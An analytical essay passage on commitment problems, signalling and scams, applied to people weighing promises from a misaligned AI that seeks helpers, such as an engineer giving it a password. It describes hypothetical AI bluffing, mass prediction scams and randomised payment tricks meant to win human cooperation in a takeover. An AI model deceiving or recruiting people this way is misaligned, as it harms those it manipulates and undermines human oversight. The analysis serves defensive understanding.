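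Suppose two states, North and South, share the revenue from a border province, which is $100 million this year and $100 million next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes all the revenue for both years, and the war costs each side $10 million. North has a 70% chance of winning now but will have only a 20% chance next year, because South is rearming.

| What happens | North gets | South gets |
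|---|---|---|
| North attacks this year | $130 million | $50 million |
| They split the revenue 70–30 in both years | $140 million | $60 million |
| South gives up everything this year, then renegotiates | $110 million | $90 million |

Both would gain from the 70–30 split, but South won't keep to it. Next year North could expect only $10 million from a war (20% of $100 million, minus the cost), so South will have no selfish reason to leave it more than that. South can't make up for this now, because even giving North all of this year's revenue would bring North's total to only $110 million. North therefore attacks, and both end up worse off than if South could have committed to the split.

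A smaller shift would be manageable. If North's chance next year were 40%, it could expect $30 million then, and $100 million now would make peace as good as war. In *Rationalist Theories of War*, Slantchev (2014) argues that states are unable to commit because of anarchy, meaning that no authority above them can enforce their agreements.

Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power. He illustrates the last with the Munich Crisis of 1938. Germany demanded border regions that contained much of Czechoslovakia's fortifications, and Hitler said he had no further territorial demands in Europe. Czechoslovakia gave up the regions under pressure from Britain and France. Less than six months later, German troops occupied Prague, which was easier because Germany already held those regions.

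A recipient's help can shift power in the same way. Before an engineer hands over a password, he can refuse or warn the AI's owner. Afterwards the AI is stronger and he has less to bargain with. He should give little weight to any term that depends on the AI staying as accommodating as it is now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states, and argues that a state might attack a rival to stop it from developing superintelligence first.

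### Can an outsider guarantee the promise?

A stronger outsider could punish whichever side breaks the agreement. The best-known evidence on this comes from civil wars. Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) reports that 20% of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, compared with 55% of wars between states. Walter argues that this is because a peace agreement usually requires rebels to disarm, after which they can't defend themselves if the government breaks its word. Negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise.

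The pattern is striking, but it rests on few cases, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that already look likely to last.

Guarantors can also break their promises. Britain and France had offered to guarantee what was left of Czechoslovakia, but did not defend it when Germany occupied it. In Rwanda, United Nations peacekeepers were overseeing a 1993 peace agreement when the genocide began in April 1994. The guarantee depended on how many casualties other countries would accept. After soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its troops, and the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270.

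It is hard to imagine who could act as guarantor for someone who has made a secret deal with a misaligned AI. The guarantor would have to know about the deal, and a government that knew would probably try to stop it. The guarantor would also have to remain stronger than the AI, and if the AI has taken control of the government, nobody may be stronger than it. Another powerful AI might act as guarantor, but then the person would have to trust that AI.

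### When the challengers stop coming

Without a guarantor, the recipient has to rely on the counterparty's own reasons for keeping its promise. In Myerson's weak court, if the ruler cheats one captain, all the captains respond, but only by staying out of his next battle against a challenger. The rarer challengers are, the less the ruler has to fear from their response.

If he stops paying, he keeps all his income until the next challenger beats him. He does at least as well by paying only if the captains' total pay is no more than this share of his income:

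p × λ/(δ + λ).

As before, p is his chance of winning, λ the number of challengers per year and δ the discount rate. The fraction λ/(δ + λ) is what $1 is worth today if it arrives with the next challenger. Dividing the total by the least that each captain will accept gives the limit in Myerson's second proposition:

n ≤ Rλp²/(c(δ + λ)²),

where n is the number of captains, R the ruler's yearly income and c a captain's cost of fighting one battle. The table uses Myerson's values of R = 90, c = 5 and δ = 0.05, and assumes even odds in battle.

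| Average wait for a challenger | λ | Largest share of income he can credibly promise | Least yearly pay a captain accepts | Most captains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 48% | 10.5 | 4.1 |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 40% | 2.5 | 14.4 |
| 20 years | 0.05 | 25% | 1.0 | 22.5 |
| 100 years | 0.01 | 8% | 0.6 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 years | 0.001 | 1% | 0.51 | 1.7 |

The limit is highest when the challenge rate equals the discount rate, which here means one challenger every 20 years. If challengers come more often, captains have less time to enjoy their pay between battles, so each demands more. If challengers come less often, captains accept less, but the amount the ruler can credibly promise falls faster than their demands, and the limit approaches zero as the challenge rate does.

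A strong court does not depend on challengers in this way, because it can remove the ruler at once. With one challenger every 1,000 years, the ruler's income would support about 176 captains instead of 1.7. So helpers who want protection after a victory need to keep the power to undo that victory. A million strangers who each gave an AI one password would not have that power.

A helper who is no longer useful may still be safe if the ruler needs other people who care how he treats her. Myerson says the model can be extended to captains who retire after a suitable reward. But the ruler's reason to honour that reward is also that he needs active supporters, and he loses that reason if he has nothing left to fear.

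### Promises to enemy soldiers

Armies make a similar offer when they urge enemy soldiers to surrender. A soldier who accepts gives up his weapon and most of his bargaining power. His captors still have a reason to treat him well if they want others to surrender.

In the Second World War, Allied aircraft dropped millions of safe-conduct passes on German troops. The best-known version looked like an official certificate and carried General Eisenhower's signature. It instructed Allied soldiers, in English, to disarm the bearer, look after him, feed him and take him out of the danger zone. A German soldier could see that it was an order to the men he would meet. He might also know that the Allies had another reason to treat him decently, because Germany held Allied prisoners. Martin Herz, who wrote leaflets for the Allies, later stressed that a true statement could still fail to persuade if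 it sounded too good, as accounts of the food in American prison camps did.

Nobody can say how many soldiers surrendered because of the passes. Interrogators met many prisoners who had seen or kept one, but a man who was surrounded and out of ammunition might have surrendered anyway.

When Germany collapsed in 1945, it no longer held Allied prisoners and so lost bargaining power over how its own captured soldiers were treated. The American and British commands then declined to class millions of surrendered Germans as prisoners of war, which allowed the commands to provide less than the Geneva Convention required. Thousands died in American camps along the Rhine, though the great majority of Germans in Western captivity survived. France kept many German prisoners at work for years and used some of them to clear mines. Food was scarce across Europe, so Germany's loss of bargaining power only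 partly explains this treatment.

### Open arms in South Vietnam

South Vietnam's Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms") programme, which began in 1963, offered communist fighters and officials who changed sides a political pardon, a stay in a reception centre and job training if they wanted it. *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971* (Koch, 1973), a study for the research organisation RAND, puts the number of defectors at more than 194,000, with a peak of 47,023 in 1969.

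The most persuasive evidence came from people who had already defected. The government sent armed teams of former Viet Cong into contested villages, where they could tell people how it had treated them. Koch calls them "living proof" that it did not kill or mistreat defectors. But their experience showed only how the government treated defectors while it still wanted more people to defect.

Potential defectors also seem to have considered whether the government would survive. Defections fell from around 1,700 a month in May 1963, at the start of a political crisis, to below 100 a month by November, when a coup overthrew President Diem. The communists were also doing better militarily and watching their own troops more closely, so doubts about the government probably explain only part of the fall.

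The government's longer-term promises were less reliable. In 1967 it promised to help defectors find work that suited their experience, but many officials did not want to reward former enemies. By the end of 1971, only five provinces had a working committee to find defectors jobs, although every province was supposed to have one. Defectors could also be conscripted after six months, so a man who had changed sides to escape the fighting could soon be fighting again.

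The government also could not reliably protect defectors from the Viet Cong, who treated defection as a capital crime. In late 1968, they entered a village near Can Tho at night and killed the entire family of a defector who had ignored threatening letters and guided allied troops to Viet Cong bases.

The total is only a rough guide to how many people believed the offer. American advisers thought that about 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 defectors were genuine. Most defectors had junior roles and personal motives, such as hunger, fear of death or concern for their families, so they may have come for immediate relief without expecting lasting protection. Koch, who had worked on the programme, drew largely on people who ran it.

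There is even less evidence on how long the protection lasted. Spot checks suggested that fewer than 2% of defectors went back to the Viet Cong, but for most of the programme the government had no effective way to find out where defectors had gone or how they were living. When South Vietnam fell in April 1975, even officials who had made their promises sincerely could no longer protect anyone.

### "I Want to Live"

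Ukraine has made offers of this kind to Russian soldiers since September 2022 through a project called "I Want to Live". Soldiers can arrange their surrender through a hotline, and a drone may then guide them across the front. The project promises to treat them as the Geneva Conventions require and publishes interviews with prisoners and footage of the camps.

Ukraine also has a selfish reason to keep Russian prisoners alive, because it can exchange them for its own people. 24 Канал's *В 2026 году Украина ежемесячно берет в плен в среднем на 107* (2026) reports that Ukrainian soldiers receive cash bonuses for taking prisoners. According to Ukrainian officials, Ukraine captured 858 more soldiers than Russia did in the first eight months of 2026.

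That figure covers all prisoners, not only those who used the project. The same report gives more than 50 million visitors to the project's website, but no number of surrenders. By December 2023, the hotline had received more than 26,000 calls, but just over 220 soldiers had surrendered through it, according to UNN's *More than 220 Russian servicemen surrendered by calling the hotline*. There was fewer than one surrender for every hundred calls, though relatives called too. Bashynskyi's *More than 300 Russian soldiers surrendered by calling the hotline* gives a slightly later count.

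Ukrinform's *Over 40,000 Russians contact ‘I Want to Live’ project over two years* relates that after two years the project reported more than 40,000 contacts and said it brought soldiers across every two days on average. If that rate had held throughout, with one soldier each time, the total would have been about 365. But Командиры Провала's *«Хочу жить»*, a Russian-language investigation from September 2026, cites official data that put the number who have surrendered in the thousands. Journalists have caused some of the confusion. The Kyiv Independent had to correct its story *Nearly 10,000 Russian soldiers surrender via I Want to Live hotline* because the 10,000 had only made contact. All these figures come from one side in the war, and that side wants its enemies to believe surrender is common and safe.

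The number of soldiers who surrender twice is much smaller but may be more informative. In July 2026 Ukraine was holding 20 Russian soldiers who had surrendered for a second time, according to Novinky's *V ukrajinském zajetí je 20 ruských vojáků, kteří se vzdali už podruhé* (2026). These men already knew what Ukrainian captivity was like and chose it again, although some may have had no other way to survive.

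They had also ended up back at the front, so the safety they found the first time had not lasted. Ukraine has a reason to keep prisoners alive because it can exchange them, but that also gives it a reason to send them home. As Командиры Провала points out, a prisoner exchange guarantees neither freedom nor life, and Russia made voluntary surrender a crime in 2022.

### The pilot who got his money

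A defector can receive a reward without lasting safety, as the case of Maksim Kuzminov shows. In August 2023, Kuzminov flew a Russian military helicopter to Ukraine by arrangement with Ukrainian intelligence. The two other men on board, who reportedly knew nothing of the plan, were killed. According to press reports, Ukraine paid him $500,000 and gave him a new identity, and he later moved to Spain. In February 2024, attackers shot him dead in the garage of an apartment building near Alicante. Suspicion immediately fell on Russia, whose foreign intelligence chief called Kuzminov a "moral corpse" after news of the killing broke.

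Ukrainian officials had reportedly advised the defector to stay in Ukraine, so his death doesn't show that Ukraine broke its promise. Ukraine could complete the payment by itself, but his safety also depended on where he lived, whom he contacted and how hard his enemies looked for him. We can't judge how dangerous defection usually is from a single murder, since defectors who live quietly seldom make the news.

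Someone who helps a misaligned AI could face a similar problem, even if the AI is honest. It could pay her in full and still be unable to stop her employer from suing her or the police from arresting her. If it promises both money and protection, she should judge each promise separately.

### What if protection costs the AI almost nothing?

The argument so far assumes that the AI keeps promises only when it gains from them. But an AI might value keeping promises for their own sake. Its developers may have trained it to be honest, and that part of the training could have worked even if other parts failed. Such an AI would still protect its helpers after its last challenger had gone.

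The recipient would need some evidence that the AI has this value, since a bluffer can claim to have it too. The promise also has to survive every later change to the AI, including any it makes to itself. And it has to mean the same thing to the AI and the recipient, because an AI could keep someone safe by locking her in a comfortable room.

Patience could also help. The ruler and captains in Myerson's model are equally impatient, but an AI might care much more about the distant future than a person does. If the ruler's discount rate were 0.01% a year and the captains' remained at 5%, a ruler who faced a challenger every 1,000 years could have about 80 captains instead of 1.7. An AI that is not certain it has defeated every possible rival may therefore have a reason to keep its supporters for a very long time, although the limit on their number still falls to zero if it becomes certain.

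Another reply is that protection would be too cheap to be worth withdrawing. Spending $50,000 a year on each of a million helpers would cost $50 billion, less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces. If an AI controlled most of that economy, even a very weak preference for keeping its word would outweigh the savings from breaking it.

But if it had no such preference, even a tiny cost would be a reason to stop. A ransomware criminal who spends $10 returning someone's files does so to persuade later victims to pay, and an AI with nobody left to persuade would lack that incentive. The cost could also be much more than $50,000 a year, because people need land, food and a stable climate, and some might build a rival AI.

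If protecting people takes few of the AI's resources, the recipient also has less reason to help. An AI kind enough to protect a million former helpers it no longer needs may well be kind enough to spare everyone else, including people who refused to help. Helping makes the recipient safer only if the AI would harm those who refused but make a lasting exception for her.

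## Which tests can recipients use, and which are cheap to fake?

A recipient can test things such as whether an AI has money, whether it has paid other people and whether it will pay her a small sum now, but she cannot test today how it will treat her once it no longer needs her. An AI that is bluffing knows she will look for such evidence, so it will supply whatever it can fake cheaply.

The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta developed a theory of trust around this problem. People cannot observe honesty, so they look for signs that usually go with it. But once people trust a sign, dishonest people have a reason to copy it. If a taxi driver in a dangerous district stops only for people at well-lit corners, robbers soon learn to wait there too. The driver then has to judge whether the sign is genuine as well as whether the passenger is safe.

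In this theory, a sign separates honest people from cheats completely if showing it is worthwhile for honest people but not for cheats, given what each hopes to gain. Any host can say the wine is safe, but a poisoner will not want to drink it first. Przepiorka and Diekmann's *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* gives a formula for this condition when someone pays for a signal before anyone trusts him. The $110 advance described earlier meets the condition because a cheat would lose money by paying it, while an honest counterparty with enough later deals would not.

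### What one passed test is worth

Few tests meet this condition fully, because some bluffers can usually afford to pass. Bayes' rule gives the value of an imperfect test. If a is the chance that a counterparty is honest before the test, h the share of honest counterparties that pass and f the false pass rate, then the chance that one that passes is honest is

ah / (ah + (1 − a)f).

Suppose that 10 counterparties out of 100 are honest and that honest ones always pass.

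| False pass rate | Honest counterparties that pass | Bluffers that pass | Chance that one that passes is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 81 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.9 | 92% |

A test that nine in ten bluffers can pass is almost worthless, however impressive it looks. In the $60 deal, the recipient needs a one in three chance of payment. If she initially thinks payment is 10% likely, a single test can change her decision only if fewer than 22% of bluffers can pass it.

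Honest counterparties sometimes fail too. For example, an honest AI with little money will fail if the recipient asks for a large advance. If half of honest counterparties pass and only 5% of bluffers do, a pass still raises her estimate that the counterparty is honest to 53%. But a failure lowers it only to about 6%, whereas failing a test that every honest party passes would prove that the counterparty was bluffing.

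The false pass rate also depends on how much people rely on the test. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models a government that meets someone who may be passing as a member of another group. People differ in how burdensome they would find it to pass, and the amount of mimicry and the effort put into detecting it determine each other. If recipients start checking carefully, fewer bluffers will try. Recipients then have less reason to check, so bluffing becomes worthwhile again.

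### A perfect record for 1,024 people

A bluffer that can reach many people can also pass by giving them different predictions. Suppose it claims to know each day whether the stock market will rise or fall. It writes to 1,048,576 people, telling half that the market will rise tomorrow and half that it will fall. The next day it drops everyone who got the wrong prediction and splits the rest again. After ten rounds, 1,024 people have seen ten correct predictions.

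This takes about 2.1 million messages. If each message costs a tenth of a cent, the bluffer spends about $2,100. It recovers that if five of the 1,024 pay $500 each for the eleventh prediction.

Skepsis' *Letters from a clairvoyant* retells the writer John Allen Paulos's version of the prediction scam, in which a supposed investment adviser starts by sending 32,000 letters. The scam may be better known as a puzzle than as a crime. Virus Bulletin's *Predictions about the prediction scam* (2008) remarked that it was absent from the internet at the time.

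Ten correct predictions would give these people overwhelming evidence that the sender is genuine if genuine forecasters wrote to as many people as bluffers do, because a guesser has only one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right. But suppose there is one genuine forecaster for each bluffer, and she writes to 100 clients. Then 1,124 people have seen a perfect record, and only 100 of them, or about 9%, got it from the genuine forecaster. The bluffer sends so many messages that any given message is very unlikely to be honest, and ten correct predictions are not enough evidence to overcome that.

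An AI could use the method to claim influence as well as foresight. It might tell half of its recipients that it will make a central bank raise interest rates, and the other half that it will prevent a rise. A recipient gains little by choosing the yes-or-no questions herself, because a bluffer that guesses will still be right ten times in a row for about one person in a thousand. She could instead ask for something that it could guess only once in a billion attempts. Or she could compare her first prediction with the first ones other people received. If she finds five other people's, the chance that all five match hers is 1 in 32. But she would have to find people whom the bluffer has since dropped, because everyone still receiving messages has seen the same predictions.

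### Fakes that cost less per victim

Writing to many people also spreads the cost of a good fake. Suppose a convincing website costs $20,000 and the bluffer can gain $100 from each person who acts. With a million recipients, the website costs two cents per person. Paying each of them $6 would cost $6 million, and the cost per person would stay the same however many there were. A recipient should therefore give more weight to evidence the bluffer must provide to her separately than to evidence it can show to everyone.

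A long conversation with each victim used to cost money because a person had to type it. Generative AI has removed most of that cost. In the week-long experiment described earlier, participants trusted the AI more than they trusted trained people.

A single operation can now fake a whole group of investors, according to a January 2026 report by the security company Check Point. From October 2025, people received text messages, supposedly from a prominent financial firm, inviting them to a WhatsApp group. Its roughly 90 members chatted in fluent Hebrew, reported profits and praised two experts. Some also wrote to victims privately, which looked like independent confirmation. Check Point concluded that the experts and the members were all fake. The members' phone numbers were unreachable, their profile pictures could not be found elsewhere online, and their messages were similar in structure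 and timing.

The group also pointed to several websites, press releases, a registered company called OPCOPRO, and an app in Apple's and Google's official stores. The app contained no trading software and displayed whatever balance the operators' server sent. After weeks of conversation, victims uploaded their identity documents and deposited money.

Check Point exposed false claims by the group with two simple checks. It compared one reported trade with market data and found that the share had never reached that price on that date. It also asked the financial firm, which said the messages were not its own. Both checks used information that the scammers did not control. Check Point, which sells protection against such scams, also inferred from how the conversations looked that AI ran them, but neither check depends on that inference.

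A recipient who searches on her own may still find material the bluffer planted. Moneysmart's *An AI investment scam journey*, a guide from the Australian government, warns that scammers design fake news and reviews to appear in search results and AI-generated answers. If she asks a chatbot whether the offer is genuine, the chatbot may base its reply on the bluffer's websites.

She can also overestimate by counting the same evidence several times. Suppose half of all bluffers can produce a good website, half can produce testimonials, half can get press coverage and half can produce an app. If she treats these as four separate tests, her estimate rises from 10% to 64%. But if the same half can produce all four, they amount to one test, and her estimate should rise only to 18%.

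### Eight tests compared

| Test | What a genuine pass shows | What a bluffer must spend | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | That a balance or payment existed | Almost nothing, even before generative AI | The OPCOPRO app showed invented balances |
| Testimonials | That it has paid others | Once the writers' time, now very little | About 90 apparently fake group members |
| Video call | Who is speaking | Once an actor, now software that imitates a face | Known frauds, but no experiment with offers like these |
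| Small withdrawal | That it will pay that sum | The sum itself, which AI does not reduce | Task scammers pay small sums early on |
| Trial task | That it pays for work of that size | The wage, less what the work is worth to it | Kartal and colleagues' players repaid low trust more often than high trust |
| Named escrow service | That it cannot simply keep the money | Little for a fake website, which AI can now build, but a lot to corrupt a real company | Contacting the named firm exposed the OPCOPRO messages |
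| Unpredictable challenge | That it has an ability at that moment | The ability itself, which AI has made cheap for text and images | Ransomware victims choose a file for the criminals to decrypt |
| Full payment first | That she will get the money | The whole reward, unless it can reverse the payment | Laboratory games with costly gifts |

A dishonest counterparty can almost always pass a test that relies on screenshots or testimonials. A recorded video is little better than a screenshot. PowerSchool learned this after its attacker sent it a video of files supposedly being deleted.

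Live video calls have become much easier to fake. According to press reports, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million in early 2024 after a video call in which AI imitated his colleagues. Trend Micro's *Reimagining Fraud Operations* lists other uses of AI-generated video, including fake endorsements and staged kidnappings. When the recipient is bargaining with an AI, a call is even weaker evidence, because the AI has no face of its own. A call could help only if a person claims to back the offer, and the recipient would then do better to meet that person or call their employer on a number she has found herself.

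The same precaution makes the escrow test useful. A link from the counterparty may lead her to a website it recently built, but if she looks up a long-established company herself and asks whether it holds $60 for her, a bluffer would have to corrupt the company or break into its systems to pass. An honest AI that is hiding may also fail this test, because a respectable company is likely to refuse its money.

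A bluffer can profit from paying for a trial task, because the work may be worth more to it than the wage. The recipient learns more by making a withdrawal, because the counterparty gets nothing in return for the money, but she learns only how it handles sums of that size.

Unpredictable challenges are a weaker test than they used to be, because anyone with a commercial AI model can now answer hard questions within a minute. Challenges that require money, legal authority or access to a particular system are still hard to fake, but both kinds test only what the counterparty is able to do.

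A recipient could in principle test an AI's willingness to pay by running a copy of it and watching whether the copy pays. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2024) analyses games in which one side can pay to simulate the other. In earlier work, simulation revealed exactly what the other side would do, and both sides could gain from it. If the other side chooses partly at random, simulation reveals only its probabilities, and Kovařík and colleagues prove that it then no longer guarantees that both sides gain in every game of trust. In the $60 deal, for example, an AI could set itself to pay 34% of the time. The recipient would see that this is above the one in three she needs to break even and accept, with an expected gain of 40 cents. The AI would expect to make $79.60, almost twice what it would make by always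 paying. A hidden AI is also unlikely to give her a copy, and the copy might behave better if it could tell that she was testing it.

Full payment in advance differs from the other tests because the recipient no longer has to judge the counterparty's honesty, at least about the money. She still has to make sure the payment is final, because a bank can reverse a card payment or return a bad cheque weeks after the money has appeared in her account.

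Experiments suggest that costly gifts can signal honesty. In one by Bolle and Kaehler (2007), described by Przepiorka and Diekmann, players could make a gift before their partner decided whether to trust them. The gift was so expensive that only honest players could gain from it, and behaviour came fairly close to what the theory predicts. In Przepiorka and Diekmann's own experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland, the chance to send a costly signal did not increase trust overall and sometimes reduced it. They think this was because many players with a selfish reason to cheat honoured their partner's trust anyway. Demanding a costly signal can therefore do harm where most people are honest, but a recipient who hears from an unknown AI has much less reason to assume honesty.

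### Comparing notes

Recipients who can find one another can also test a counterparty by comparing how it treated them. Suppose an AI pays most people but cheats a random 5%. If a recipient hears from 60 others, chosen at random and all truthful, she has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of hearing about at least one broken promise.

She often needs far fewer reports. The $60 deal is worth accepting unless the AI cheats at least two recipients in three. If it does, there is a 96% chance that at least one of three truthful reports will come from a victim. An engineer who would risk a $200,000 job for a promised $300,000 needs a better than two in three chance of payment. Eight reports would be enough to detect a worse record, but they would have to come from people the AI had promised similarly large sums.

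The calculation depends on who is reporting.

| Sixty reports about an AI that cheats 5% of recipients | Chance that at least one mentions a broken promise |
|---|---|
| All from truthful recipients chosen at random | 95% |
| 30 truthful and 30 fake | 79% |
| 3 truthful and 57 fake | 14% |
| All truthful, but four victims in five stay silent | 47% |

A bluffer can easily produce 57 satisfied customers, as the OPCOPRO group did. A recipient should ignore anyone the AI introduces to her, and give little weight to strangers in a forum it could flood with its own accounts. People she knew before the offer arrived are better witnesses. If an AI wrote to a million randomly chosen people in the United States, it would reach about one person in 340. Someone with 300 acquaintances would have a 59% chance of knowing at least one other recipient. The two would still have to mention the offer to each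 other, which is less likely if the AI has asked both of them for something they are ashamed of.

### When the counterparty has paid everyone so far

Even truthful reports of past payments can't expose a counterparty that pays everybody until a single final default, as a Ponzi scheme does. The US government's guide *Ponzi Scheme* explains that the organisers pay earlier investors with later investors' money, and that the scheme tends to collapse when recruits become hard to find or many people withdraw at once. Until then, 60 or even 60,000 investors can truthfully report that they received every payment. Honest funds and Ponzi schemes both pass this test, so the false pass rate is 1 and the reports should not change an investor's estimate of whether a fund is honest.

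Some investors have tried to beat such schemes by pooling information. In *The Postmodern Ponzi Scheme*, Moore, Han and Clayton followed 1,576 online schemes between November 2010 and August 2011. The schemes promised returns of between 1% a day and 440% in ten minutes. Moore and colleagues believe that many investors knew these were frauds and hoped to withdraw their money before the schemes collapsed. Monitoring websites helped them by listing the schemes, apparently investing small sums of their own and reporting when the payments stopped.

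Half of the schemes in the study lasted no more than about 28 days, but one in ten lasted over ten months. An investor who earns 2% a day needs 50 days to get her stake back. Most of the schemes had collapsed by then, although those with lower rates tended to last longer. A report that a scheme paid yesterday therefore doesn't guarantee that it will pay for another 50 days.

Investors' ratings gave little warning of collapse. On the four monitoring sites that published comparable figures, users rated schemes 60% on average one week before they collapsed, while the sites' operators rated them 22%. On one site, the users' average was 96%. Moore and colleagues point out that existing investors had a strong reason to vote for their scheme because they needed newcomers' money. The operators may have been no better at predicting when a scheme would end, since they expected every scheme to collapse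 and may have rated nearly all of them low.

The operators' independence is also uncertain. Moore and colleagues found no evidence that the sites colluded with one another, but *Orchestrated Crime* (Neisius and Clayton, 2014), a later study of the same business, concluded that the earlier study had not properly understood the sites' role. *Investigating the concentration of High Yield Investment Programs in the United Kingdom* (Agarwal and Vasek, 2022) found a decade later that the schemes had survived the publicity.

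An AI's helpers could have the same conflict of interest as these investors. If their rewards depend on its plan succeeding, they gain by persuading others to help, even if they have doubts. Their reports would be most useful about promises that have already come due. If the AI has promised everyone a reward after it takes power, it has not yet kept or broken any of those promises, so recipients can't learn whether it will keep them by comparing notes, however many of them do so.

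Recipients could all ask for their money at once, which a Ponzi scheme cannot survive. Bernard Madoff's clients could withdraw money for many years, until requests for about $7 billion helped bring down his fund in December 2008. But an honest bank that has lent out its deposits can also fail if every customer wants cash on the same day, so a failure is weaker evidence of fraud than it seems.

### Mexican savers and the patient bluffer

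Repeated small checks can sometimes build justified trust. In *How Debit Cards Enable the Poor to Save More*, Bachas, Gertler and colleagues (2021) studied families in Mexico who received government benefits through savings accounts at Bansefi, a state bank. The bank had only about 500 branches, and most families withdrew almost the whole payment at once. From 2009 the government gave them debit cards, at different times in different places. The cards let them withdraw money and check their balance at any bank's cash machine. The typical family lived 1.3 kilometres from a cash machine, compared with 4.8 kilometres from a Bansefi branch.

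An earlier version of the paper, Bachas, Gertler and colleagues (2017), follows nearly 350,000 accounts over five years. The share of families with savings in the account rose from 13% to 87% within two years of receiving a card, but only 16% started saving immediately. Convenience alone cannot explain why most of the others waited, because the cash machines were just as easy to use on the first day.

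Bachas and colleagues think the families checked their balances to find out whether the bank would quietly take their money. They checked about one more time in their first four months with a card than in a four-month period two years later. Checks became less frequent as savings grew, including within individual accounts. In a separate survey, people who had held a card for longer than the median of 14 months were 33% less likely to say that distrust of the bank kept them from saving.

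The cards arrived at different times in different places, which provides good evidence that they increased saving. The evidence that checking balances built trust is less direct, because the bank could not record these checks before people had cards. But the researchers tested several other explanations, such as difficulty with the machines, and found little support for them.

The families' checks would soon have exposed a bank that took a hidden fee every month, so each unchanged balance was a reason to worry less. They would not have exposed a bank that planned to wait and then take everything, and such a bank could have taken far more by waiting. At the time of the early checks, half of the balances were 55 pesos (about $4) or less. At 55 pesos each, 350,000 accounts would have held only around $1.5 million. Bachas and colleagues estimate that savers were building towards an average of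 1,008 pesos ($78), which would come to about $27 million across the same number of accounts.

Such a thief shows savers the same balances as an honest bank until the day of the theft. Savers who checked every day instead of every month would only discover the loss sooner. The families' old habit of withdrawing nearly everything at once would have protected them better against such a bank.
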